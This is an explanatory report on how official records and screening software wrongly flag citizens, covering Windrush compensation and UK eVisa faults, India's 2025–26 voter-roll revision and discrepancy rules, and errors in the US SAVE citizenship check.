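Some Windrush residents were British citizens. Children born in Britain before 1983 were citizens by birth, whatever papers their parents had. Commonwealth citizens who had settled before 1973 could register as citizens until the end of 1987, and some did. Most of the rest were citizens of Jamaica, Barbados or another Caribbean state who had indefinite leave to remain in Britain. Of the 2,658 people the taskforce had documented by September 2018, 91 per cent received British citizenship and the others had their indefinite leave confirmed, which suggests that most had not been citizens before.

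Williams nevertheless urged ministers to admit that they had seriously harmed "people who are British". Westminster Brief's *Windrush Compensation Scheme* records a June 2026 debate in which a member of the House of Lords objected to official use of the word "immigrants" for them. Many had arrived with the same citizenship as people born in London, gone to school in Britain and never doubted that they belonged there. The legal difference between citizenship and indefinite leave still mattered, because a British citizen can spend ten years in Jamaica and come back, while someone with indefinite leave loses it after more than two years away.

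Windrush residents whom Britain treated as foreigners were usually not stateless under the 1954 Convention's definition, because Jamaica or another state regarded them as its nationals. The term "administrative statelessness" applies at most to victims who were already British citizens but whom officials refused to document. The others lost the ability to prove their right to live in Britain, and many could no longer use that right as a result.

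### Compensation

The government opened a compensation scheme in 2019. By the end of December 2025 it had received 11,133 claims and made a final decision on 10,696, according to a Home Office answer in Parallel Parliament's *Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2026). Of these, 9,061 were fully closed. A minister told the Lords in April 2026 that the scheme had paid more than £124 million on 3,866 claims (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 14th April 2026*, 2026). That is an average of about £32,000 per claim.

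At least about 5,200 closed claims ended without a payment. Some were probably duplicates or withdrawn, but the government's Windrush Commissioner is concerned about the "high rate of nil awards". In *Reflecting on 2025 and the road ahead*, he recommends an independent review of the causes and says survivors have told him that legal advice can transform a claim.

The peer who objected to the word "immigrants" said that, for the same claim, people received £11,400 without a lawyer and £83,200 with one. The minister replied that the government had made significant changes to the Windrush compensation scheme in January 2026. *Ethel and Albert's fight for Windrush Compensation is not over*, by the Manchester legal charity GMIAU, describes the charity's court challenge to the scheme, which the charity considers inherently unfair.

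### From missing papers to no papers

The Home Office now records most migrants' right to stay electronically, in an eVisa. It first gave digital status to EU citizens under the EU Settlement Scheme, then extended it to others. According to EIN's summary of a study by Derya Ozkul and Marie Godin, nearly all migrants living legally in Britain have had to prove their rights through an online account since June 2025, and physical permits no longer count. Almost all eVisa holders are foreign nationals, so a faulty eVisa puts their residence in doubt but not usually their nationality.

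An eVisa removes one cause of the Windrush scandal because an official record exists, so nobody should need to find fifty years of bills. But if the record is wrong or will not open, the holder has nothing else to show an employer, landlord or airline. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* describes a fault from early 2026 that showed an old application as still pending on people's accounts. This "ghost" application stopped them from updating their passport details. Few people reported the fault, but those affected could not correct it themselves.

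The frequency of such faults is disputed. The3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in Britain, had received 1,877 reports of problems when it published *The Digital Status Crisis*. The group compared its reports with Home Office figures for two large incidents, concluded that fewer than 0.2 per cent of problems reached it, and estimated that nearly 940,000 people could be affected. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two incidents, and because people may be much more likely to report a fault that makes them lose a job than one they barely notice. The Home Office has since released the number of errors it corrected each month from September 2025 to May 2026, but these figures come only from people who used its online form (the3million, 2026).

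In November 2025 the Open Rights Group and 18 other organisations asked the data protection regulator to investigate. According to Computer Weekly, they complained that the Home Office refuses to issue any alternative proof while the errors persist. They want a physical or digital backup for when the account doesn't work.

The government answers that it has issued more than 10 million eVisas and that the "vast majority" of holders use them without problems, Computer Weekly reports. Both sides could be right, because even the3million's estimate implies that about nine in ten holders are unaffected. In September 2026 the immigration inspectorate called the introduction of eVisas "highly commendable", according to EIN's *Border inspector commends implementation of eVisas and ETAs*. The number of staff working on physical permits had fallen from 320 to two. But the inspectors assessed whether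 the programme had delivered the expected benefits, such as savings and fee income, not how often records were wrong. Two months earlier the Home Office had published *Confirm your immigration status to your carrier before travelling to the UK* (2026), guidance for people whose airline cannot verify their status.

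## What happened when India's election software flagged voters as suspect?

In June 2025, India's Election Commission, the independent body that runs the country's elections, began trying to link every voter to an electoral roll more than twenty years old. This attempt caused the trouble in India, whereas Britain's lists went wrong mostly because the Home Office attached the wrong immigration status to the right person. In December 2025, the commission's software flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, about one voter in six, because a name, an age or a family tie broke one of its rules. Officials and judges decided who stayed on the roll, and about 2.7 million people could not vote in the state election in April 2026.

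Losing a place on the roll does not end anyone's citizenship or make them stateless. But it can lead to a citizenship case, because in May 2026 the Supreme Court told the Commission to refer to the central government anyone whose citizenship it doubts.

### What voters had to prove

The Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls started in Bihar with an order of 24 June 2025. Officials usually update the rolls with small corrections, but this time every voter had to return a form by 25 July or be left off the draft roll. Local officials called booth-level officers took the forms from house to house.

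The Commission accepted Bihar's 2003 roll, from its last intensive check, as evidence that the people on it were eligible. Anyone else had to produce at least one of eleven documents, such as a passport or birth certificate, according to Chief Justice Surya Kant's Supreme Court judgment in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026). Younger voters could also need papers for one or both parents, because their citizenship depends partly on their parents'.

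The list left out three documents that many poor people do have: the ration card, the voter card and the card for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. The Commission argued that voter cards could not help verify the roll because they are issued on the basis of the roll itself. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to accept Aadhaar cards, but only as proof of identity.

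Bihar's roll fell from 78.9 million names to 72.4 million in the August draft. The Commission said that 2.2 million of the people left off had died, 0.7 million were enrolled more than once, and 3.6 million had moved away or could not be found. After claims and objections, the final roll had 74.2 million names.

### How mapping was meant to help

In October 2025 the Commission extended the revision to 12 more states and territories and changed the rules to reduce paperwork. Voters who could trace themselves or a relative to the rolls of 2002–2004, a process the Commission called "mapping", no longer had to show documents. Only "unmapped" voters would have to. Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, said the burden of proof was moving from citizens to the database.

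The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, described the procedure after interviewing officials and watching the software in use. Booth-level officers linked each household by hand to the old roll for their area, then typed the details from the voters' forms into an app. No written rule said who counted as a relative. Kumar told reporters that a father, an uncle or anyone of that generation would count, but booth-level officers generally accepted only parents and grandparents.

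Mapping seemed to work. In West Bengal's draft roll of 16 December 2025, about 3.2 million of 70.8 million voters were unmapped. The rate was only about 2 per cent in Malda and Murshidabad, two districts bordering Bangladesh where one would expect many recent migrants if the rolls were full of them.

But by then the Commission had switched on another check, which searched for "logical discrepancies" among people whom officers had already mapped. In Uttar Pradesh, lists of suspect voters appeared on officers' phones just days before the draft roll was due. A booth-level officer there said he had finished his work and now had to start again.

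### Five rules and one family

The software applied five rules, which The Reporters' Collective obtained from inside the Commission's process. A hypothetical farmer, Sheikh Karim, appears on the 2002 roll aged 52. Five of his children were under 18 then, so they name him on their forms. Two grandchildren also name him because nobody can find their parents on that roll.

| The software flags a voter if | Who in the family breaks the rule |
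|---|---|
| more than six voters name the same person on the old roll | All seven |
| the parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | The youngest son, born when Karim was 47 |
| the grandparent is less than 40 years older | A granddaughter 36 years younger than Karim |
| the relative's name differs from the old roll | A daughter who writes "Sk Karim", the usual short form |
| the voter's sex does not fit the name | A grandson called Noor, if the software takes this for a woman's name |

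Each rule is meant to catch a possible sign of fraud. As in Assam's family-tree check, a stranger might falsely claim an ancestor from the old roll, and too many descendants or an impossible age could expose him. But the first rule flags all seven of Karim's real descendants, just as it would flag six real descendants and one impostor. The third rule is also inconsistent with the second. Karim was 18 when his daughter was born, and she was 18 when she had his granddaughter. Both births satisfy the parent rule, but the resulting 36-year gap between Karim and his granddaughter breaks the grandparent rule.

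The thresholds may also have varied. Officials in Uttar Pradesh described a minimum age gap of 18 years between voters and their parents, and 50 years between voters and their grandparents. Without a published manual, voters could not check which rule had caused them to be flagged.

In *Documents at the Indian border*, Ray describes a family on a river island in Murshidabad, where she has done fieldwork for five years. Her host, Rashid, received a notice that the election software had flagged him for having more than five children. He took papers for all five of his children to a hearing in March 2026, but officials still removed two of his sons from the voter roll.

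The five rules are fixed ones that a clerk could apply by hand, although several accounts call the software AI. Machine learning was probably used only to read the old rolls. The Commission also runs an older program that looks for people enrolled twice. On 24 November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that this program's accuracy varied and that many of the people it flagged were not enrolled twice. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission switched the program back on eight days later.

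### Reading the old rolls

The comparison depended on paper rolls that the Commission had digitised in a hurry. A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the digitised rolls, and that he did not know whether they were 95 per cent accurate or 60. Even 95 per cent accuracy, if that means one name in twenty was misread, would create about 3.5 million false mismatches among West Bengal's 70.8 million voters.

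Most of West Bengal's 2002 rolls were in Bengali, and the software converted the names to English before comparing them. Members of the Oraon community usually write one of their surnames as "Xalxo", but the software produced "Khalkho" from the Bengali and reported a mismatch (The Reporters' Collective). It also flagged people whose families had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md" or changed "Chattopadhyay" to "Chatterjee".

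Other errors arose because the software misread pages. For *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters*, Upadhaya (2026) interviewed Rejanul Karim Tarafdar, a former secretary of the state's madrasah board who had helped to run elections. The software had misread *pita*, the Bengali for "father", as *pata*, and had merged his name with his father's. A researcher also showed Upadhaya entries in which Abdul Jabbar appeared as "Ahhh Jabbar" and Santu Das as "Sabji Das".

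On 29 December, West Bengal's election office admitted in an internal letter to "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls. It let officers excuse unmapped voters from a hearing if their names appeared on the paper copy.

### From 13.1 million flags to 2.7 million removals

The software flagged 23.5 million people in Madhya Pradesh, even more than in West Bengal. That was 41 per cent of the state's voters, compared with 17 per cent in West Bengal. Madhya Pradesh is in the middle of India and has no foreign border, so if the flags were finding migrants from Bangladesh, the rate should have been far higher in West Bengal. The difference makes more sense if the flags mainly reflected the quality of the records. The Reporters' Collective writes that officials in several states, startled by the numbers, stopped trying to check everyone flagged.

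In West Bengal the checks went ahead.

| Date | Stage in West Bengal | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Flagged for logical discrepancies | 13.1 million |
| 2 January 2026 | Still flagged | 9.5 million |
| 24 January 2026 | Hearing notices prepared, including for unmapped voters | Over 15 million |
| 28 February 2026 | Undecided when the final roll came out | 6.01 million |
| April 2026 | Unable to vote while their appeals were pending | About 2.7 million |

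Nobody published the reasons why the number of flagged voters fell from 13.1 million to 9.5 million. In at least one state, the Commission kept adjusting the software during the revision, and booth-level officers had some freedom to clear small errors. Officials told the press that only 2.4 million of the 9.5 million would have to attend a hearing. The Commission then added new filters, and by late January it had prepared notices for more than 15 million people.

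Indian law leaves these decisions to a registration officer in each constituency. The Commission told the Supreme Court that no notices were automatic and that officers signed each one "after application of mind". Two of these officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over ten hours, each notice would get 36 seconds. A senior state official said that officers simply had the system print the notices for an area, and that whether this counted as applying their minds was "a question of degree".

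Sheik Afsar Ali, a tailor working in Kolkata, travelled more than 100 km to his hearing. He lost a day's pay and spent nearly ₹1,000 on travel and photocopies. Most people submitted papers, but officials could not check them all in time, and the Commission and the state government disagreed over whether the state had supplied officers who were senior enough.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court asked the Calcutta High Court to lend serving and retired judges to decide the remaining cases, and expected the work to take about ten days (Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026)). Eight days later, 6.01 million cases were still open. According to The Wire, about 2.7 million people could not vote in the April election because their appeals were pending. By July, more than 3 million appeals were waiting for tribunals set up to hear them (Hindustan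 Times' *Deletion from electoral roll doesn't take away citizenship* (2026)).

Even if all 2.7 million people the judges removed were among the 13.1 million the software flagged, about four in five of those flagged stayed on the voter rolls. This gives a rough idea of how often the flags were wrong. The true share of wrong flags may well be higher, because some of the people removed are probably citizens who lacked the right papers. It could also be lower, because officials may have removed some flagged voters before their cases reached the judges.

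### Did the flags fall more heavily on Muslims?

Malda and Murshidabad, two districts with Muslim majorities, had few unmapped voters but many discrepancies. They accounted for 1.93 million of the 6.01 million cases still open on 28 February. In the Kolkata constituency of Bhabanipur, Muslims are about 20 per cent of the population but were 57 per cent of the voters with open cases, according to figures Upadhaya reports from the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata think tank.

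According to Ray, Muslims make up 34 per cent of all 9.1 million people removed from West Bengal's roll and 27 per cent of the population, while Hindus make up 63 per cent of those removed and 70.5 per cent of the population. By these figures, a Muslim was about 40 per cent more likely than a Hindu to be removed. But about 5.8 million of the 9.1 million were removed before the hearings began, many because they had died or moved, so the total is a poor measure of the software's effect.

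Religion is also hard to count, because Indian electoral rolls do not record it. Analysts usually infer it from names, and some Bengali surnames, such as Mondal and Biswas, are common among both Hindus and Muslims. Amrita Priyadarshinee, a 26-year-old science graduate, would probably be counted as Hindu by this method, though her parents are named Mohua Islam and Abdul Gani. She went to a hearing with her passport and her father's documents, but nobody would tell her what the problem was. Her booth-level officer guessed that the software had flagged her because her surname differs from her parents' surnames.

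Sabir Ahamed, a public-policy researcher who has studied the data, thinks the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. He believes the Commission invented the discrepancy category to trap people who had already produced their papers. The evidence so far does not establish intent. Rules that penalise large families, and software that mishandles "Md" and "Sk", would affect Muslims more whatever their designers wanted. Measuring the bias properly would require comparing how often the flags were wrong for each group, and the Commission has not released the data needed to do that.

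Women may also have fared worse, since many change their names when they marry. Upadhaya puts women's share of the removed names at 53.6 per cent, and Ray puts it at over 61 per cent.

### The Commission's case and the judgment

The Commission had a serious argument for revising the rolls. Bihar's last intensive check was in 2003, and since then people had moved to cities, died or enrolled twice. Parties of every kind had complained about the rolls, and the Commission said that even its opponents in court accepted the need for a revision. Non-citizens may not vote, so it has to be able to ask about citizenship. It also pointed to safeguards, including repeated home visits, a published draft, notice and a hearing in doubtful cases, a reasoned decision and two levels of appeal. It added that nobody had appealed against the last 366,000 deletions in Bihar, though this does not prove the deletions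 were right, because people who cannot afford a hearing seldom appeal.

The petitioners replied that people already on the roll are legally entitled to be presumed citizens, and that the revision reversed this by making them prove their citizenship again.

On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission on every main point. It held that the presumption survives but does not prevent a fresh check, and that asking voters for documents does not reverse the burden of proof. That may be right in law, but a voter outside the old roll who produced no documents could lose their vote, which in practice is much the same as bearing the burden.

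The court also ruled that the Commission may look into citizenship only to decide who belongs on the roll. Removing someone means the Commission was not satisfied with the evidence, and the person can still claim to be a citizen. *Removal From Electoral Roll Doesn't Mean Loss Of Citizenship* (Jain, 2026) reports that the court repeated this point in July in a case from West Bengal.

The judgment concerned Bihar, where the Commission had not used the discrepancy rules, so it did not decide whether West Bengal's notices were lawful. That question is still before the court in a separate case (Bhattacharya and Devadasan). The court ruled six months after Bihar voted. Verfassungsblog's *Power Without Oversight* (2026) argues that the court's own concern about leaving voters in prolonged uncertainty was a reason to pause the revision before the election. Faizan Mustafa, a law professor and vice-chancellor,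 told The Wire that the judgment does not give the number of people who received a hearing and a reasoned decision.

### How a voter check becomes a citizenship case

The court ordered the Commission to refer doubtful cases to the authority that decides citizenship for the central government. In Bihar, the Commission had four weeks to refer people it had removed from the roll because it thought they were not citizens. The authority must hear each person, preferably before the next election, and anyone it finds to be a citizen goes back on the roll.

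The software flagged Sheikh Karim's youngest son because his father was 47 when he was born. If an officer rejected the son's papers, the officer would still have learned nothing about where he was born. But if the Commission recorded the case as a doubt about citizenship, it would have to refer the case, and the son would have to answer a question about his nationality that nobody had asked before the software compared his age with his father's.

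The court's directions leave unclear which removals count as doubts about citizenship. One direction covers people the Commission believes are not citizens. Another is broader and requires a referral whenever the Commission is not satisfied that someone meets the legal conditions for enrolment. Under the broader wording, a mismatched name could be enough for a referral. The directions also do not specify who has to prove what before the authority. In India's tribunals for suspected foreigners, the burden of proof falls on the individual.

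Writing about the judgment in the Indian Express, Bhattacharya and Devadasan warn that referring everyone removed from the roll for clerical errors could leave people without rights for decades. They cite Assam, where officials marked several hundred thousand people as doubtful voters in 1997 and many still have no decision. Roy warns in *How SIR can start a citizenship determination process it cannot decide* that the process could end in statelessness, though removal from the roll would be only the first step.

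Some politicians have threatened or penalised people removed from the roll before any decision on their citizenship. Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament in December 2025 that the government would use the revision to "detect, delete and deport". Bihar's chief minister said that people left off the roll would lose government benefits. West Bengal's new chief minister cut off welfare for people left off his state's roll, except those with appeals pending. His government has told districts to build holding centres for suspected foreigners, and Ray cites reports of at least twelve people detained in two border districts without legal representation. The reports do not show that the software had flagged any of them.

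### Where the revision stands in December 2026

The revision now covers most of India. Its third phase, for 367 million voters in 16 states and three territories, began in May, and by late June officials had deleted about 60 million names nationwide in a year (Deccan Chronicle's *Mother of Democracy* (2026)). In mid-October it had not yet started in Himachal Pradesh, Jammu and Kashmir, and Ladakh (The Indian Awaaz's *ECI directs States to conduct Special Summary Revision of electoral rolls* (2026)). Bihar, West Bengal and other states that have finished the revision have returned to ordinary updates.

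The software is still flagging people. In Maharashtra it flagged 12.2 million of 77.2 million voters, about half of them for logical discrepancies, and 97 per cent of those flagged had completed verification by early November (Hindustan Times' *Maharashtra SIR* (2026)). In Delhi, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and a former deputy prime minister, L. K. Advani, received notices (The New Indian Express' *Delhi SIR* (2026)). S. S. Sandhu, one of the election commissioners, also received one, for a "Discrepancy in Name". The Commission accepted his papers and kept him on the roll (Prokerala's *SIR notice* (2026)).

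The Commission has softened the procedure. In September it told booth-level officers to collect documents from flagged voters at home (Hindustan Times' *Got SIR notice over unmapped or logical discrepancies?* (2026)). In November it told seven states, including Delhi and Maharashtra, to help people they had marked as absent, moved, dead or duplicate to submit new forms (Hindustan Times' *EC gives fresh chance to voters excluded from draft SIR rolls* (2026)). Challenges from Delhi, West Bengal and three other states are still before the Supreme Court. The India Forum's *Can the SIR be Rectified?* (2026) calls for auditing the finished rolls and re-enrolling everyone wrongly removed.

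On 25 November the Commission ordered 26 states and territories to compare their rolls with the data from the revision, which will produce a new set of flags. This time a booth-level officer must visit every flagged voter (Prokerala's *EC orders verification of suspected errors in electoral rolls* (2026)). One such officer in Kolkata told The Reporters' Collective last winter that if he had been free to review the cases himself, half the people summoned from his area would not have needed a hearing.

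## How often does the US citizenship database flag citizens by mistake?

American states can check voters' citizenship through SAVE, a federal tool that searches Social Security, passport and immigration records. It flags only about one in every few thousand voters as a possible noncitizen. But when election offices investigated the flagged voters, they found that at least a fifth were citizens, and in some counties more than half were.

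Software finds the records and flags people, but state and county officials decide who stays on the voter roll. A citizen flagged by mistake first risks losing their ability to vote, and the flag may also lead to a criminal investigation. It does not take away their citizenship or make them stateless.

### From checking benefits to checking voters

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE). Since 1987, SAVE has helped government agencies decide whether immigrants qualify for benefits such as health care. Although SAVE is often called a database, the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains that it only queries other federal databases, so any mistakes in them carry over into its results.

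Election offices seldom used the old version of SAVE, for reasons Friedman and Orey (2026) list in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. Each search cost money, and officials had to enter people one at a time, using an immigration number that voters do not give when they register. The old version also had no access to Social Security records, so it could not confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen.

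In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS had 30 days to rebuild its SAVE system. The agency dropped the fees, let states upload thousands of records at once and allowed searches by full Social Security number or just the last four digits. It also connected SAVE to Social Security data and, some months later, to passport data.

The Texas Tribune, which investigated the system with ProPublica, reported that David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, boasted to election activists that his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks. His superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the work was reckless or untested. That August the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2025) complained that the agencies had published no evidence of the new system's accuracy. By September Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters.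 DHS published its formal notice of the changes, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, at the end of October.

### Whom the search misses

SAVE first checks the citizenship entry in a person's Social Security record. If that entry shows a noncitizen, SAVE then checks other databases. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the entry may never be updated. The Social Security Administration wrote that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship, in a letter that the Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, obtained during a lawsuit.

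Suppose a nurse from the Philippines gets a Social Security number in 2005 and becomes an American citizen in 2015, after marrying and changing her surname. Her Social Security record still lists her as a foreigner. If she has a US passport, the passport data should show that she is a citizen, but USCIS added those data only after Texas and Missouri had run their first searches. If she has no passport, the best evidence is her DHS naturalisation record. SAVE needed her immigration number to search for that record. The state never had the number, so SAVE had to find it using her other details, and could fail if the names differed. Her case combines an out-of-date status, the main fault in Britain's lists, with a failure to match records, as in Assam.

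Some citizens born abroad are even harder to find. A child born overseas to American parents may be a citizen from birth but have no official record of it. A child who immigrated as a permanent resident may have become a citizen automatically through a parent, while government files still list the child as a permanent resident. USCIS told Congress that these were the most common cases in which its staff wrongly identified someone as a noncitizen, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes using SAVE to purge voter rolls, quotes an earlier report, published by the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2018, saying that the system left out some naturalised citizens and some citizens born to American parents abroad.

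The first searches in Texas and Missouri, described below, could not use the passport data, so their results may overstate how often SAVE now flags citizens by mistake.

### What the national totals count

By mid-January 2026, states had checked 49.5 million voter registrations and DHS had referred about 10,000 cases, or about one in 5,000, to investigators, according to a USCIS spokesman cited in FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. Some of the people referred were citizens, but it is not possible to tell how many from the total.

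The Washington Times reported that by March the system had processed about 60 million voter queries and helped to flag more than 25,000 possible noncitizens. It had also found more than 330,000 dead people, so by numbers alone it has been far more useful for identifying dead people than noncitizens.

In the summer of 2026, DHS claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. In *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) report that the department later treated these data as preliminary in messages to the states. DHS also claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most had only applied to register and were never on the rolls (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). Nevada officials said that all 185 voters DHS had identified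 as noncitizens in their state were citizens (Rivas, *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*).

### What counties found when they checked

In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson, announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens, about one in 6,600 voters. Her office did not verify the names before sending them to the counties, and it told clerks to demand proof of citizenship from people whose status they could not confirm.

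Some counties checked flagged voters' citizenship with the state's driver's licence agency, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a licence. Others wrote to the voters. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and received data from 97 that had used either method. In those counties, just over 5 per cent of the flagged people had proved to be citizens.

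This is a minimum, because it counts everyone who did not answer a letter as correctly flagged. In Denton County, staff could establish the status of only 26 of the 84 people flagged. Twelve were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. Between 14 per cent of the county's flags were wrong, if none of the remaining 58 people were citizens, and 83 per cent, if all of them were. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, suspected that most were citizens, but he removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed.

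| County | People flagged | Cleared as citizens | How officials cleared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | Voters supplied proof |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | Licence agency had proof on file |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 in December 2025, 65 by a later county count | Licence agency had proof on file |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | Revised list in January 2026 |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | Revised list in January 2026 |

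The two counts for Travis County would put the share of wrong flags at either 11 or 67 per cent. The higher figure comes from the county's filing with DHS, which The Washington Times reported in May 2026. Raw Story, a left-leaning news site, reported in *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) that Nelson's office announced the results of the whole effort in September and acknowledged how error-prone it had been.

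Missouri looked up only about 6,000 voters, whom it already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens. Missouri still told counties to stop the people on its lists from voting while the state checked them. Clerks recognised neighbours, colleagues and people they had registered at naturalisation ceremonies on the lists. Brianna Lennon, who runs elections in Boone County, found that one of her staff had helped to register the second man on her list on the day he became a citizen.

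When Missouri sent out revised lists in January, St. Louis County's list had shrunk by 81 per cent and Boone County's by 55 per cent. USCIS had told the state that one voter's result changed because of access to passport data. The percentages count only the flags removed as the data improved, and some of the 133 people still on St. Louis County's list may also be citizens, for example if they naturalised and never applied for a passport.

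### The 22 per cent figure

The broadest check so far is a December 2026 report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It used detailed records from four jurisdictions and found that 22 per cent of the people flagged there were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026).

*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens. This is the share of flagged voters who were wrongly flagged, not of all voters. If SAVE had flagged one in five of all voters, the Texas list would have had about 3.6 million names instead of 2,724.

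If the same 22 per cent applied to the 25,000 people flagged nationally by March, about 5,500 of them would be citizens. That is about one wrong flag for every 11,000 of the 60 million queries, so SAVE can be right about almost every citizen it checks and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. This estimate is rough because four places with good records may not resemble the rest of the country, and it could easily be too low if citizens elsewhere did not answer their letters.

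### The agency's 98 per cent

USCIS reports a much better figure to Congress, saying its staff got the right answer in 98 per cent of manual checks in 2025, down from 99 per cent in 2024. That year the agency also cut its target from 99 to 97 per cent. It blamed more complex cases and the loss of many experienced employees in the 2025 government buyouts.

After the computer search, a USCIS employee looks into cases where a person claims to be a citizen and the records disagree. The 98 per cent figure measures how often that employee is right, so the remaining 2 per cent should not be applied to every voter. Two per cent of 60 million would be 1.2 million, nearly fifty times as many people as SAVE had flagged.

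The figure also does not show how many wrong flags reach county clerks. Texas and Missouri sent out lists that contained many citizens, whatever the accuracy of the manual checks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which is also suing DHS over SAVE, made a similar objection when the federal housing department used a 1 per cent error rate to justify a new rule. EPIC argued that this statistic had nothing to do with verifying US citizenship. It added that Congress's auditors had found that USCIS lacked sufficient controls to ensure that agencies completed the extra checks SAVE prompted them to do.

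### What defenders say

Broderick defends SAVE by saying that it only supplies information. If it confirms that someone is a citizen, the voter is fine, and if it can't, the state has to decide what to do. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that no system is completely accurate. When The Texas Tribune and ProPublica asked him whether barring voters before checking the results was a problem, he called that a "good point".

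The system does find people who should not be on the rolls, such as the 14 in Denton County who had stated on their forms that they were not citizens. The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole check of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) expects SAVE to make little difference to elections and perhaps to improve the voter rolls slightly.

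Utah's experience supports treating SAVE as a screen. State officials checked 2 million voters against driver's licence data, which left 71,314 whose status was unclear. SAVE reduced these to 8,836, and staff reviewed the remaining files and reduced the number to 486. In January 2026 the state announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. Without SAVE, staff would have had eight times as many files to read. But if Utah had removed everyone whose status was still unclear after the SAVE check, it would have taken thousands of citizens off the rolls. Friedman and Orey report that a second audit in April found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones.

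Checking a roll against federal data can also expose faults in a state's own records. Michelle Burchill, the Republican recorder of Yavapai County in Arizona, wanted to tell her voters that the roll had no noncitizens, according to Votebeat. In an account for Yavapai County, she describes finding voters whose motor vehicle records had apparently changed to show them as noncitizens without her office's knowledge. She could not get any agency to explain the changes. She also found dead people still registered. The changed motor vehicle records could be wrong, so each of these voters still needs an individual check.

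Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which favours more data sharing to find noncitizen voters, told The Washington Times that 98 per cent was pretty good for a government program. She praised both SAVE and E-Verify, another USCIS system, which employers use to check whether new staff may work. The government says E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. E-Verify had more trouble in its early years, so such systems can improve.

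E-Verify's figure is a share of everyone checked, so it is comparable to SAVE's rough one in 11,000, not the 22 per cent. SAVE looks better on that basis, but its estimate counts only the mistakes that somebody discovered. The two systems also check people in different circumstances. A new employee has just given the employer their details and is there to sort out a problem, whereas a voter may have registered thirty years ago, have moved since, and learn of the flag only from a letter that might not reach them.

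Nikhel Sus, a lawyer for the groups suing DHS, argues that the government is using old systems for something they were never designed to do and needs permission from Congress. In practice, he says, voters have to prove their own eligibility.

### The court case

The League of Women Voters, EPIC and others sued over the 2025 changes, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the changes on 22 June 2026. *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the judge found violations of federal privacy protections. The government asked the court of appeals to suspend the ruling while it appealed. According to Law&Crime, only one of the three appeal judges, Gregory Katsas, would have granted the request. He stressed that Congress had required the program and that many federal benefits depend on it.

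The government went to the Supreme Court on 8 September, also arguing that the groups had no standing, or right to bring the case. On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the court allowed the expanded system to resume. Its order decides whether states may use SAVE during the litigation but does not address whether the tool is accurate enough.

### What a wrong flag can lead to

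A flagged citizen may have to produce naturalisation papers within weeks to stay registered to vote. Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and naturalised years ago, kept her registration in Denton County this way. Others may discover the problem only when they try to vote, and the county then has to reinstate them.

Broderick told a conference that people whom SAVE flags as noncitizens are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation, because falsely claiming citizenship when registering to vote is a crime. By March 2026 the department's investigators had received more than 20,000 names. If a fifth of those were citizens, about 4,000 people would have been suspected of a crime because of outdated records.

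Most naturalised citizens can prove their status with a certificate. Someone born abroad to American parents who never obtained any record is at greater risk, because an official may ask for proof that does not exist. Such a person would be administratively stateless if officials kept refusing to recognise them as a citizen, but several more steps would have to follow a voter-roll flag before that happened.

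Errors in parents' records would matter more if a baby's citizenship depended on them. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to deny citizenship to children born in the United States if their mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Federal judges blocked the order that year. Under such a rule, an official registering a birth would have to check the parents' status. If the mother had a temporary visa and the father had naturalised, but government records still listed him as a temporary worker, their child could be refused recognition as an American. If neither parent's country of origin recognised the child either, the child could be stateless from birth.

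## Can faces, fingerprints or speech show a person's nationality?

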